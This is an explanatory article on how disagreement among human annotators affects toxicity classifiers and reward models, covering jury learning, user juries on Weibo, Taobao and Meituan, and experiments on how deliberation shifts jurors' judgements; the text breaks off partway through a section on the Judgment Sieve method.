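# Jury Learning and Digital Juries: Training AI Models on Contested Value Judgements

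## Why contested labels force a choice of judges

Digital juries and jury learning are two ways to settle questions on which informed people disagree, such as whether an online comment is toxic or whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable. A digital jury puts the case to a panel of ordinary platform users. Jury learning, introduced in *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), predicts how each member of a chosen panel would judge a case and uses the predicted votes to decide it. Both respond to a problem with how people build classifiers, the programs that sort text or images into categories.

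Most classifiers are trained by supervised learning. A company or research group collects thousands of examples, pays annotators to label them, and adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. It then tests the model on labelled examples kept out of training. Training and testing both need one right answer per example, but several annotators label the same example, partly to guard against individual mistakes, and they often disagree. Developers usually settle the disagreement by majority vote, treating the label with the most votes as the "ground truth" and discarding the others.

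Majority voting works well when the question is whether a photo contains a cat. Someone who answers no to a picture of a cat has probably misclicked, and four other people can safely outvote them. When the question is whether a comment is toxic, the outvoted person may not have made a mistake. Gordon and colleagues point out that keeping every label in the training data doesn't solve this problem, because a model that must give one answer makes the fewest errors by giving the largest group's answer. In a later dissertation, *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement*, Gordon (2023) calls the result an "aggregate pseudo-human".

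### One comment, five annotators

The dataset behind the jury learning model gives an idea of how often this happens. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) collected it for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a scale from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic"). Kumar and colleagues recruited 17,280 US residents as raters through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each of them $1 to rate 20 comments and answer questions about themselves.

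One of the tweets called its target "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Two raters found it very toxic (3), one moderately toxic (2), one slightly toxic (1) and one not toxic at all (0). A yes-or-no classifier needs that scale cut in two, and the majority label depends on where the cut falls:

| What counts as toxic | Votes for "toxic" | Votes for "not toxic" | Majority label |
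|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly toxic or worse | 4 | 1 | Toxic |
| Moderately toxic or worse | 3 | 2 | Toxic |
| Very toxic or worse | 2 | 3 | Not toxic |

Gordon and colleagues set the cutoff at "slightly", while Kumar and colleagues set it at "moderately" when they tested existing classifiers. With either cutoff, the tweet enters the training data as "toxic", just as a comment does when all five raters find it extremely toxic. The entry doesn't show that one rater saw nothing wrong, or who the other four were. With the cutoff at "moderately", replacing the rater who chose 2 with someone who would have chosen 0 would change the tweet's label to acceptable.

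Chance largely decides which five people see a comment. In a pilot with ten raters per comment, Kumar and colleagues found that five ratings came within 10% of the ten-rater result for 78% of comments, but not for the other 22%. The raters' identities and experiences also matter. With other traits held constant, the odds of rating a random comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for others, 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content, and only 0.78 times as high for people who had witnessed it. A classifier trained on this pool's majority labels therefore has an implicit jury, because it imitates the majority view of people whom nobody chose as judges. In this pool, 71% of raters were white and 40% were between 25 and 34.

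Gordon and colleagues calculate that annotators disagree with each other 35.9% of the time over the whole dataset, with the cut at "slightly". (The tweet above splits raters four to one, so four of its ten possible pairs disagree, slightly more than average.) A random sample of internet comments would contain far more bland ones and show more agreement, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately picked more of the comments likely to divide people. They scored comments with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, and oversampled the range of scores in which pilot raters had split most.

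### Mistakes, unclear rules and values

Some of that disagreement has nothing to do with values. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) identifies five sources of labelling problems, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten people who had worked on annotation teams. An annotator can fail to follow the instructions (error), the instructions can leave the answer open (ambiguity), or the example can contain too little information (impossibility). The annotator can also be the wrong sort of judge for the job, as when an AI fills in labels meant to record human preferences (identity). Finally, the answer can depend on the annotator's own values and beliefs (subjectivity).

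*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives good examples of the cases in the middle. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", one annotator may mark Berlin as a place and another as an organisation, unless a rule covers city names that stand for governments. Whether a comment with a reclaimed slur is hate speech can depend on who wrote it, so a rule doesn't help an annotator who doesn't know who the writer is.

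Better instructions fix the Berlin case because the project can choose an answer without disadvantaging anyone and tell the annotators what it is. For toxicity, there is often no such answer to give them. Two people can understand the word, the comment and the instructions and still disagree about how rude a comment must be to count as toxic.

An experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, complicates this. Three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using a short definition, and the third answered the same question using detailed guidelines. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.20 in the first group and 0.15 in the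 second, so the short definition alone did not improve agreement. With the detailed guidelines, it reached 0.78.

So sufficiently detailed instructions can raise agreement a great deal, even on a question of values, and Harvey and colleagues list better instructions among the remedies for subjectivity. But those guidelines told people to apply one specified belief in place of their own, so the high kappa doesn't show that they came to share it. The labels no longer reflect the disagreement, which is now about who writes the guidelines. Such labels may suit a social media company that wants a model to enforce its existing policy, but they don't show what users think of a post.

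In a small study using *ToxiREX*, a dataset of Reddit threads, some disagreement remained after annotators corrected their mistakes (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026). Three annotators reviewed their differences on what 47 English comments implied, fixed their own errors, and marked the cases in which different answers were all correct. Before the review, the share of comments with identical answers ranged from 34% to 82%, depending on the question. Afterwards, at least 72% of comments were free of real disagreement on each question, and the annotators attributed most of the remaining disagreement to differences of perspective. The sample was very small, and the annotators had already agreed that every comment in it had a toxic implication, so it may have left out the hardest disputes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, reports a similar result from Sandri and colleagues (2023),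 who found that subjectivity was the main source of disagreement in labelling offensive language.

### The Disagreement Deconvolution

A cheaper way to tell a slip from an opinion is to ask the same person twice. Someone who misclicked will probably answer differently the next time, while someone with a settled view will repeat it. Researchers rarely do this. Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), cited by Harvey and colleagues, found such repeat measurements in just 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing.

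Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) built a correction on this idea in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They define an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times with no memory of earlier answers. Let p be the probability that any one answer differs from the primary label. On a yes-or-no question, two answers from the same person clash when exactly one of them has flipped, so the rate of self-contradiction r is

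r = 2p(1 − p), and therefore p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

The next step removes the expected noise from each label's share of the votes and rescales what is left:

corrected share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p).

In the toxicity data, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments that split about 60 to 40. This implies a probability p of roughly 0.18 that any one label differs from the person's steady view. Correcting for this inconsistency turns a 60-to-40 vote for "toxic" into about 65 to 35, so more than a third of people still consistently hold the opposite view.

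Gordon and colleagues then scored classifiers against these individual opinions instead of the majority label. They mainly used ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Their data was a Jigsaw set of 1.8 million comments, separate from Kumar's, with four to ten annotators per comment. Against individual opinions, even a hypothetical model that predicts every majority label correctly scores only 0.73. The best published model had scored 0.95 against majority labels, which made the problem look nearly solved.

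The drop from 0.95 to 0.73 thus sets a real model's old score beside an ideal model's new one. For a like-for-like comparison, Gordon and colleagues trained a model with a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition, and its score fell from 0.973 to 0.726. I find another of their numbers easier to picture

The ideal model caught only 49% of the individual "toxic" judgements, because the rest came from people who were in the minority.

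Careless labeling explains very little of this gap. The ideal model scores 0.70 without any correction for noise, so removing people's slips raises its score by about 0.03 or 0.04. Consistent differences between people account for the rest. The gap nearly closes on tasks with a clear answer. The same procedure gives an ideal model 99.7% accuracy at picking the meaning of an ambiguous word and 91.1% at naming what is in a small photo, compared with 62.6% at judging whether a news article is credible.

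The exact figure of 0.73 deserves less weight than the size of the drop. A second way of estimating p, which needs no repeated questions, puts the ideal model at 0.81. Someone who consistently misreads the instructions also counts as holding an opinion. And the ideal model returns only yes or no, whereas a model that ranked comments by the share of people likely to object could have a higher ROC AUC. Gordon and colleagues fairly reply to this last point that a platform must ultimately remove the comment or leave it up.

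Classifiers have improved enormously since 2021, but when people disagree, even a stronger model can't give a single yes-or-no answer that matches everyone's labels. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that data annotation still mostly treats disagreement as noise. Jigsaw is leaving the field, and its Perspective API will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to the service's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Anyone who builds a replacement will have to choose whose labels to test it against.

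### Ratings, preferences and rewards

For ratings on a scale, researchers often use mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. For the tweet rated 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0, a model that predicts 2 for everybody is off by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so its MAE is 1.0. No other single number does better, so a model can only improve on this by predicting each person's rating separately.

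Chatbots trained on preference labels have the same problem as toxicity classifiers. A preference label records which of two model answers a person judged better. Developers use many of these labels to train a reward model, a second model that predicts such choices and gives any new answer a score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If annotators disagree about which answer is better and the reward model gives each answer only one score, the scores can match only some of the annotators' judgements.

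*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) proposes sorting tasks by how subjective they are before deciding how to handle disagreement. A team should resolve disagreement when a task has a true label, because a dissenting answer is probably wrong, and keep it when people have to draw on their own background and beliefs. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whose view the finished model will follow.

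### Three things called a jury

In this literature, a jury is a limited group of people whose separate judgements combine into one decision. Writers use the word for three quite different arrangements.

- **People who meet or vote online.** Platform users look at an actual case and decide it, with or without discussion. Their votes are real, and each new case costs more of their time.
- **Predicted votes of real annotators.** This is jury learning. Each seat belongs to someone who labelled part of a dataset, but that person never sees the new case, and the verdict is only as good as the predictions.
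- **Panels made only of AI models.** Several language models judge the same item and a program combines their answers. No particular person stands behind any seat. Munir and colleagues warn that model judges may replace varied human views with a single homogenised one, in which case a unanimous panel would tell us little about what people think.

All three borrow the courtroom's idea of several judges and one verdict. The two that involve people can borrow more. In jury learning, Gordon and colleagues default to twelve seats because American courts do, although the method works with other numbers. They fill each seat by drawing at random from the annotators who fit its description. Juries of platform users also draw on the appeal of being judged by one's peers. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, point out that the fairness of this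 depends on the assumption that the same jury would judge similar cases alike.

Unlike jurors in court, the jurors in jury learning hear no evidence and never speak to each other. The person who sets up the jury also decides beforehand how many seats go to, say, conservatives or Black women, whereas a court's random draw leaves that to chance.

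## How a jury of platform users decides a case

A platform that wants its users to judge disputes has to rebuild a court's procedure online, or decide which parts to skip. Fan and Zhang (2020) describe that procedure in *Digital Juries*, and later studies build on their model. (Fan had already explored the idea in a student design project at Harvard, according to Harvard MDE's *Doing social media justice*.) The model has five stages, and the platform has choices to make at each one:

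1. **Jury selection.** The platform decides which users may serve and how to pick a panel from them. It can draw jurors at random, take volunteers or reserve seats for certain groups.
2. **Onboarding.** New jurors learn the rules and what the job involves. A short explanation may do, or the platform can make people pass a test.
3. **Case trial.** Jurors look at the disputed post or transaction. The platform decides how much context they get, whether the accused user can reply, and whether jurors see anyone's name.
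4. **Consensus formation.** Jurors vote alone or talk first, and the platform sets the number of votes needed for a verdict.
5. **Outcome enforcement.** The platform either carries out the verdict or treats it as advice. It may also allow an appeal.

Fan and Zhang built two versions of the jury and tested them with 82 people in groups of six. In one, jurors cast a single blind vote, each separately rating how toxic the content was and recommending what to do about it. In the other, jurors met in a chatroom for at least four minutes before voting, and could stay longer and change their votes. Fan and Zhang compared both with a "status quo" condition, in which participants saw the platform's decision and its reasons but had no say.

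Participants rated the juries above the status quo on legitimacy, trust, equality, fairness and care, but not on efficacy. They also rated the chatroom version above the blind vote on care. Of the three options, 55% of participants liked the status quo least, compared with the roughly 33% expected if they had ranked the options at random, so there was a real preference for juries. The other 45% liked one of the juries least. Those who favoured the status quo said it saved time, and they placed more trust in the expertise of paid moderators and algorithms. Hu and colleagues separately tested whether a jury that talks would judge a similar case the same way again, by hiding from jurors that they had deliberated together before.

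Participants also disagreed about the last stage. Some wanted the platform to enforce the jury's decision, while others thought it should only be a recommendation.

The people giving these ratings had just served as jurors. They liked having a say, but that doesn't tell us how users would feel after a jury deleted their posts. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) found, however, that users see expert panels as more legitimate than digital juries. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a later survey of 3,000 Americans about hypothetical juries.

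### Juries on Chinese platforms

Companies were running juries long before Fan and Zhang's experiment. eBay India opened a "community court" in 2008, where buyers and sellers judged disputes over feedback. The best-documented examples are Chinese. Weibo, a site similar to Twitter, and Alibaba, which owns the shopping site Taobao, both set up juries in 2012. The second-hand marketplace Idle Fish followed in 2017, the question-and-answer site Zhihu in 2019 and the food delivery company Meituan in 2020.

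Much of what outsiders know about juries of platform users comes from three accounts. *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo's Community-driven Content Moderation System* (Zhao and Hu, 2025) analyses eleven million cases from Weibo's public records for 2012 to 2021. *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms* (Kwan, Yang and Zhang) uses voting data obtained from Taobao. *Eat, Click, Judge* (Ye), published by the English-language news site Sixth Tone, describes Meituan's "cyber jurors".

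| Platform | Typical case | Who may serve | How jurors vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo (original system) | One user reports another for verbal abuse or harassment | Active users who apply and meet minimum requirements, such as being 18 | Randomly chosen jurors vote separately within 24 hours |
| Taobao | A buyer wants a refund and the seller refuses | Users registered for over a year, with a good credit history, who pass exams | The first side to reach 16 votes wins (7 for part of 2017 and 2018) |
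| Meituan | A merchant challenges a negative review | Users with a verified account and recent purchases who complete five mock cases | The majority decides if more than 11 users vote |

Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, also has user juries. Yu's *Digital Jurors* (2025) describes how they vote blind on content moderation cases, without discussing them. Jurors on Weibo and Taobao don't discuss cases either. *Unravelling Online Public Jury and Fairness on Digital Platforms*, by Zeng, Yang and colleagues, studies a peer-to-peer medical insurance platform whose jurors decide contested claims and can interact with each other.

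Taobao's system shows how the five stages can work at large scale. By the end of 2018, 1.7 million users had cast over 100 million votes on 16 million cases. Some cases came from the platform itself and concerned aggressive language in reviews or exaggerated advertising, for example. Refund disputes were more controversial, because a verdict for the buyer costs the seller money. A buyer whose goods don't match the description can take the dispute to Taobao's customer service or to the jury.

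Taobao waits until enough cases of one type have built up, shuffles them into batches and sends each batch to a random subset of jurors. This makes it hard for anyone to pack the jury with friends. Jurors see the evidence from both sides but not the parties' names, and they vote independently. A case closes as soon as one side reaches 16 votes, so a jury has at least 16 members and at most 31 (15 votes each, plus the deciding one).

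From August 2017 to January 2018, a side needed 7 votes to win a case on Taobao. The median case in that period took 73 minutes to decide, compared with 22 hours under the 16-vote rule. Customer service usually takes three or four days. The smaller jury may not explain the whole difference between the two rules, because Taobao also changed how many cases it sent out when it changed the rule.

When the buyer wins, Taobao freezes the payment or takes the money from the seller's deposit. Users can appeal, but Kwan and colleagues found that fewer than 100 of more than 600,000 cases were marked as appealed.

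Weibo's juries decided far fewer cases, about 259,000 (the sum of Zhao and Hu's figures for each type of case). By the end of 2021, 76,131 people had served, and the median juror had voted nine times. Weibo's jurors, unlike Taobao's, could see both parties' profiles. The reported user could write a defence, and jurors had to post a reason with their vote. Verified experts replaced ordinary users in misinformation cases and appeals. Weibo promised to base its final decision on the jury's verdict. People found guilty of verbal abuse usually lost one or two "credit" points, and Weibo often deleted the post.

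The vote has consequences on all three platforms in the table. A seller can lose money, a Weibo user can lose credit points, and a restaurant critic can lose a published review. But Weibo kept a great deal of power, because its staff decided which reports a jury would see. They could rule on a report themselves, send it to a jury, dismiss it or ignore it. Over the whole decade they ignored 56% of reports and sent about 2.3% to juries, although they sent 11.9% between 2012 and 2014, when the system was active.

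The cases that reached a jury were seldom close, and the reporting user won about 96% of them. Zhao and Hu think Weibo may have used juries, even though the cases were easy, because it wanted public backing for decisions that could cause trouble. Excluding reports that Weibo ignored, a case with one complainant had a 2.3% chance of going to a jury, compared with 37.8% for a case with more than three. This difference fits their explanation, since the number of complainants may measure how much attention a case attracted as well as how bad the post was, but Weibo hasn't published its reasons.

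Users accused of verbal abuse won 2.7% of the cases decided by a jury, compared with 0.23% of those decided by Weibo's staff. Because the staff chose which cases the jurors saw, this gap isn't enough to show that juries were more lenient. In Zhao and Hu's regression, which adjusts for the type of case and for harmful language, juries were more likely than staff to side with the complainant in several categories. They conclude that juries and staff didn't differ systematically.

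Jurors also seem to have lost interest in the work. Zhao and Hu measured this through the reasons people gave for their votes, scoring each reason by how rare it was:

score = −log₂(share of all reasons that are identical to this one).

A reason that only one person ever wrote scores 22.14 bits. Jurors entered "Decide." more than 1.2 million times, and it scores 2.12 bits. Average scores fell over time among people who joined in the same month, and later recruits started with lower scores than earlier ones. In 2013, a growing number of jurors typed a space or a random punctuation mark instead of a reason. Over the same period, complainants won more and more often.

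A juror who explains a vote with a stock phrase hasn't necessarily ignored the evidence, since an obvious insult may need little explanation. Still, 2,862 of the 47,282 jurors who voted at least five times voted guilty every time. They may have read every case carefully, but their votes alone don't show whether they did.

### Buyers and sellers on Taobao's jury

Sellers on Taobao complain that buyers, who make up about 80% of jurors, side with other buyers. Kwan and colleagues tested this on 618,329 refund disputes between June 2016 and February 2018, in which 155,520 jurors cast 6.2 million votes.

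The researchers could not know who deserved to win a given dispute, so they compared jurors who voted on the same case. Since Taobao assigns cases more or less at random, buyer and seller jurors should vote for the seller equally often if they judge by the same standard. But seller jurors were 4.07 percentage points more likely to vote for the seller. Just under 40% of all votes go to sellers, so seller jurors were roughly 10% more likely than buyer jurors to side with the seller.

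Buyers and sellers disagreed more in ambiguous cases. Kwan and colleagues called a case ambiguous if its first three votes split two to one. They then measured disagreement using only the fourth to seventh votes, so that they weren't measuring the same votes they had used to classify the case. The gap between buyers and sellers was about 3.3 points in clear cases and 4.5 points in ambiguous ones.

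The gap also widened when jurors saw their own side losing. Taobao shows returning jurors how their earlier cases ended. A buyer who had voted for the seller in four out of ten cases, and saw that the majority had done so in six, would tend to favor buyers more strongly next time. An increase of one standard deviation in this difference added about six points to the gap, more than doubling the average.

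Experience reduced it. Jurors earn 10 points for each refund dispute they judge, whether or not they agree with the majority, and Kwan and colleagues estimate that

gap between sellers and buyers = 23.37 − 1.86 × ln(1 + experience points).

The gap is about 23 percentage points for complete beginners. It falls to 1.3 percentage points at the median level of experience, which Kwan and colleagues describe as a 95% reduction. But that is the median across votes, and a juror at that level has judged more than 10,000 cases. The median juror has fewer than 150 experience points, for which the equation gives a gap of around 14 percentage points. The overall average gap is low because the busiest 1% of jurors cast more than 70% of the votes.

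Kwan and colleagues followed the same jurors over time to check whether biased people quit sooner. The gap shrank as individuals gained experience, which suggests that practice itself helps. In the data from the 7-vote period, however, this was statistically clear only among people who had served on at least 25 different days.

Kwan and colleagues tested whether this bias changes verdicts by simulating 500 days of cases, with jurors who joined, left, gained experience and voted as the real ones did. They then reran the simulation with everyone voting like a buyer, and again with everyone voting like a seller, assuming that a neutral verdict lies somewhere between the two. Under the 7-vote rule, the bias changed at most 2% of outcomes. That is a small share, but 2% of the disputes in their data would be about 12,000 cases.

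Enlarging the jury helps only a little. Raising the requirement from 7 votes to 16 reduced the number of affected outcomes by only 4% to 17% in the simulation, and cases could take twice as long. A larger jury averages out random mistakes, but not a bias that most jurors share. It also brings in more beginners, because experienced jurors respond first. In the 7-vote period, the first voter had about 243,000 experience points on average, while the thirteenth had about 76,000. Recruiting many new jurors could make the problem worse for the same reason.

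Kwan and colleagues had more success with a rule that assigns jurors to a case based on its first few votes. Cases with divided votes go to experienced jurors, and cases where the votes heavily favour one side go to beginners. This reduced the effect of the bias on outcomes by 40% or more. It also gave beginners more practice, on cases where their leanings were unlikely to change the outcome.

This is a sensible way to run a refund service, but it gives the disputed cases to an even smaller group of heavy users. Buyers and sellers may also differ partly because they know different things. A seller may recognise a customer's trick, and a buyer may know how misleading a product photo can be. There is no correct verdict to compare against, so a smaller gap between the two groups means that jurors agree more, not necessarily that they are right. Most of Taobao's verdicts reflect the habits of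 a few thousand people whom nobody chose to represent the rest, and the implicit juries behind classifiers trained on majority labels have a similar problem.

### Why people serve

Taobao rewards its jurors only with points and a rank from Level 1 to Level 8. Because the points don't depend on agreeing with the majority, jurors have no reason to guess what everyone else will say. A platform that rewarded agreement might get more consistent verdicts, but it would learn less about what each juror thought.

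Yu interviewed 15 jurors from Douyin and Weibo. Some saw the work as a civic duty, and some did it for entertainment. Yu also describes it as "hope labor", meaning unpaid work that people do because they hope it will lead to something later. The sample is too small to show how common these motives are.

It is easy to see why people find Meituan's cases entertaining, and some have gone viral among young people. In one, a restaurant added sliced carrots to a dish although the customer had asked for none, and in another, a customer blamed a restaurant's bad service for a breakup. Revenge is another motive. Kwan and colleagues mention disgruntled shoppers who join Taobao's jury to get back at sellers in general, even though they don't know which seller they are judging.

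Early enthusiasm doesn't guarantee that jurors will keep up their effort. Zhao and Hu cite interviews by Kou and colleagues (2017), which found that Weibo users were keen to take part in governing the site but struggled with the system. Zhao and Hu blame the drop in effort partly on the lack of incentives and suggest rewards or a chance to discuss cases. On Taobao, points and ranks keep some jurors active, but a quarter of those in the data judged only one case.

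### Juries and political polarization

A jury might affect people who never serve on it by changing what they see. Micek and Solovey (2024) used Reddit posts to test how jury moderation affects the polarization of political communities in the United States. They prepared one set of 210 posts for liberal participants and another for conservatives. Reddit's volunteer moderators had acted on 100 posts in each set.

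Micek and Solovey took the chatroom design from Fan and Zhang and asked jurors to agree unanimously on a decision, such as deleting a post or banning its author. A new group of participants then spent two weeks reading either the feed moderated by the juries or the one moderated by Reddit's moderators, and answered questions about their politics before and after.

The choice of system had no significant effect on how far left or right people placed themselves, or on how warmly they felt about each party. Readers of the jury's feed became slightly less socially polarized, and readers of the other feed slightly more so (p = 0.023). Social polarization covers things like whether someone would mind a relative marrying a supporter of the other party. I think this difference is weak evidence, because Micek and Solovey tested three kinds of polarization, and a standard correction for three tests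 would require a p-value below about 0.017.

Jurors from both parties thought the process was fair and were satisfied with the results, although conservatives saw it as a less legitimate use of a platform's power than liberals did. Readers had similar opinions of the two feeds. Micek and Solovey count this in favour of juries, since users gain a say and the content seems no worse. But the study was small and short, and it grouped people by their politics, so a mixed jury that had to agree on the same post could turn out very differently.

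### Where the juries stand in 2026

Outsiders cannot easily tell which of the Chinese juries are still active at the end of 2026. Weibo effectively suspended its original system in 2014 without a clear explanation, around the time that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, was gaining power. The company brought juries back in 2021 but gave users a smaller role. Zhao and Hu's 2025 paper describes the new version as current, with hundreds of jurors on each case and complainants still winning most cases by large majorities. Yu presented the interviews with Weibo and Douyin jurors in August 2025. The detailed figures for Taobao stop in 2018. Ye's article describes Meituan's juries as increasingly popular but doesn't establish whether they still operate.

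None of these platforms appears to have said publicly that it trains AI models on its jurors' verdicts. Outside researchers have started to use such data. One group collected 6,000 public e-commerce disputes, each with the evidence and a 17-person jury's verdict, and uses them to test AI systems that imitate a jury.

Weibo's published verdicts would be a poor test of this kind, because a program that always ruled for the complainant would get about 96% of them right.

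## What discussion does to jurors' judgements

Jurors on Weibo, Taobao and Douyin vote without talking to each other, while Fan and Zhang's chatroom jurors could argue and change their votes. A label collected before discussion records what one person thought of a comment, but one collected afterwards also depends on who else was in the room and what they said.

A juror may change a vote because someone supplied a missing fact, because the group worked out what the rule means, or because holding out against everyone else is uncomfortable. The new label is the same in each case. Suppose the person who rated the "little lunatic" tweet 0 had changed their rating to 2 after talking with the other four raters. They might have learned that the target was a victim of a harassment campaign, realised that the scale was meant to cover mockery, or just noticed that they were outnumbered.

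### Facts, rules and pressure

Discussion can clarify a rule in a way that outsiders can check and apply. For *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), senior researchers separately rated sentences from reviews of scientific papers, discussed their disagreements, and could then change their ratings. They had trouble telling a harsh tone from a firm one. They agreed that a word outside their list of emotive language is assertive, not toxic, if deleting it would weaken the criticism. But the project also used a 50-sentence trial to pick the two raters who agreed most, and only those two rated the main set of 300. Agreement in the main set therefore partly reflects how the raters were selected.

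Two people can also agree while both misapply a rule. *Beyond the Keyword* (2026) describes 1,000 Arabic posts labelled for types of anxiety. Two of the paper's authors reviewed the labels against the guidelines and changed 120 (23.5%) of those on which the original annotators had agreed. One rule about news reports accounted for 57 of the changes. The second reviewer checked labels that the first had proposed, and may have anchored on them, so only the first round measures independent agreement. The same caution applies to the ToxiREX review, because Schouten and colleagues' annotators could see each other's answers while correcting their own, and some corrections may have been concessions.

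*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) shows how to separate persuasion from pressure in an experiment on AI judges. Language models judged whether candidate answers were correct, saw the other judges' verdicts and reasoning, and judged again. Their verdicts converged strongly. The experiment then repeated the second round with real verdicts but no reasoning, with random verdicts and boilerplate reasons, and with only a request to look again. The random verdicts were enough to produce most of the convergence. People may be less suggestible than these models, so the effect can't be assumed to be as large in human juries. But the same design would work for them, by comparing a jury that hears arguments with one that sees only votes.

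### Disagreements that discussion can resolve

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues had already run a comparison like this with people in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018). They recruited 316 Mechanical Turk workers and assigned each worker one of two tasks. The first was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place, and 25 of the 40 sentences had known right answers. The second was to decide whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, using 40 reviews that had all split earlier annotators three to two.

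Workers labelled ten texts alone and highlighted the words that supported their choice. Software then put the workers into groups of three, with exactly one dissenter on each disputed text. The groups discussed the text in a chatroom under pseudonyms, in two rounds an hour apart. Each member then chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable", without seeing the others' new answers. A case counted as resolved only if all three chose the same one of the two original labels.

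Discussion made workers more accurate on the sentences with known answers. Schaekermann and colleagues also tested 26 people who saw how others had voted but couldn't talk to them, and 24 who only looked at the sentences again. Neither group improved detectably. These groups were small, but the results suggest that workers improved because of the arguments rather than the vote counts. *Cicero* (2018) reports an even larger gain on a word association game with right answers, where several turns of discussion raised individual accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%.

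Because these cases have no right answer, the main question is whether a group can agree. Groups were less likely to resolve a case if members blamed the disagreement on personal taste, vague definitions or contradictory evidence in the text. In the researchers' model, if everyone in a group called the case subjective, the group's odds of resolving it were about one ninth those of a similar group in which nobody did. Members gave these reasons after the discussion, though, so some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree on it.

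Surprisingly, disputes about sarcasm were no harder to resolve than disputes about where someone had lived. Some disagreements on a subjective task come from simple oversights, as when one worker reread a review and realised that the whole thing was a joke.

Highlighting the same words made no difference to whether opposing sides reached agreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) helps explain this, using a dataset in which annotators labelled posts and marked the words behind their decision. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 73.1% had marked substantially overlapping words. These pairs had noticed the same insult but disagreed about whether it counted as hateful, so pointing to it again probably wouldn't help.

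Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that their procedure discouraged groupthink, because groups that began two against one settled on the majority's label only about half the time. But the remaining cases include unresolved ones as well as wins for the dissenter, so this doesn't show that one person persuaded two as often as two persuaded one. The "irresolvable" option also gave dissenters an alternative to agreeing that jurors who must reach a unanimous verdict don't have. On the other hand, workers had a reason to agree, because they had been promised an extra 50 cents per case if the whole group gave the correct answer.

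### Bringing the same jury back

Earlier research gave Hu and colleagues reason to doubt that a jury would decide two similar cases the same way. If the first person to speak influences the second, and both influence the third, a chance remark could lead the same people to a different verdict.

Simply bringing a jury back is a poor test, because jurors who recognise each other may repeat their old verdict or return to their old roles. Hu and colleagues therefore changed each juror's pseudonym, so the jurors discussed a parallel case by text without realising that they had already deliberated together. According to the legal news site JD Supra, 1,403 people took part in 259 online trials and responded to several scenarios, alone or in a group.

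The juries were as consistent as individuals. JD Supra reports that the juries were consistent about 63% of the time. Hu and colleagues also combined the answers of people who hadn't talked to each other, and these "nominal groups" were consistent only about 46% of the time.

A simple example shows how pooled votes can be less stable than individual ones. Suppose two of five jurors always vote to remove a certain kind of comment, two always vote to keep it, and the fifth votes at random. On average, these jurors repeat their own votes 90% of the time, but the majority verdict repeats only half the time because the fifth juror decides every case.

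Hu and colleagues attribute part of the juries' consistency to group polarization, in which a group ends up with a more extreme version of the view most members held at the start. In an experiment in Colorado, liberals who already favoured an international climate treaty favoured it more strongly after discussion, while conservatives went from slightly negative to strongly opposed. According to Lindell's book chapter on deliberation, the usual explanation is that members process information in a biased way and hear a lopsided set of arguments. Lindell also cites studies in which deliberation reduced polarization, so the effect depends on how the discussion is set up.

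In Hu and colleagues' juries, discussion hardened the initial majority's opinion. *Evolutionary game model of group choice dilemmas on hypergraphs* (2021), which uses data from mock juries, quotes a similar view about courtroom juries, that "small group pressures produce consensus out of the initial majority". This is hard to prove from verdicts alone. *Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations* (2017) finds significant correlations between jurors' decisions, but jurors who agree may have influenced each other or reached the same view separately.

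Discussion must have helped in some way besides hardening majorities. If it only turned a three-to-two majority into five to zero, the verdict would be the same as in a simple majority vote, and no more repeatable. Perhaps having to give reasons steadied the jurors' judgements, since it might lead them to apply the same standard the next time.

This kind of consistency is also narrower than what a platform's users would want. The Weibo jurors who voted guilty every time were perfectly consistent. A platform rarely brings back the same jury, so a user whose post was deleted would care more about whether a different jury would have kept it up, which Hu and colleagues' repeat trials don't measure.

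Delaying the vote might weaken the initial majority's influence. In *A Deliberative Democrat in the Jury Room*, a juror who has facilitated discussions professionally describes persuading a court jury not to vote early. The jury spent half a day on the evidence instead. This is only one anecdote, but an online jury could easily delay its vote too, and researchers who need pre-discussion labels could still collect them privately.

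### Judgment Sieve

Most juries discuss a case to decide that case. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, have people discuss a few difficult cases and write guidelines for the rest. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Each rater gives a range of acceptable ratings for an item instead of a single number.
2. Software calculates one score for ambiguity and another for disagreement.
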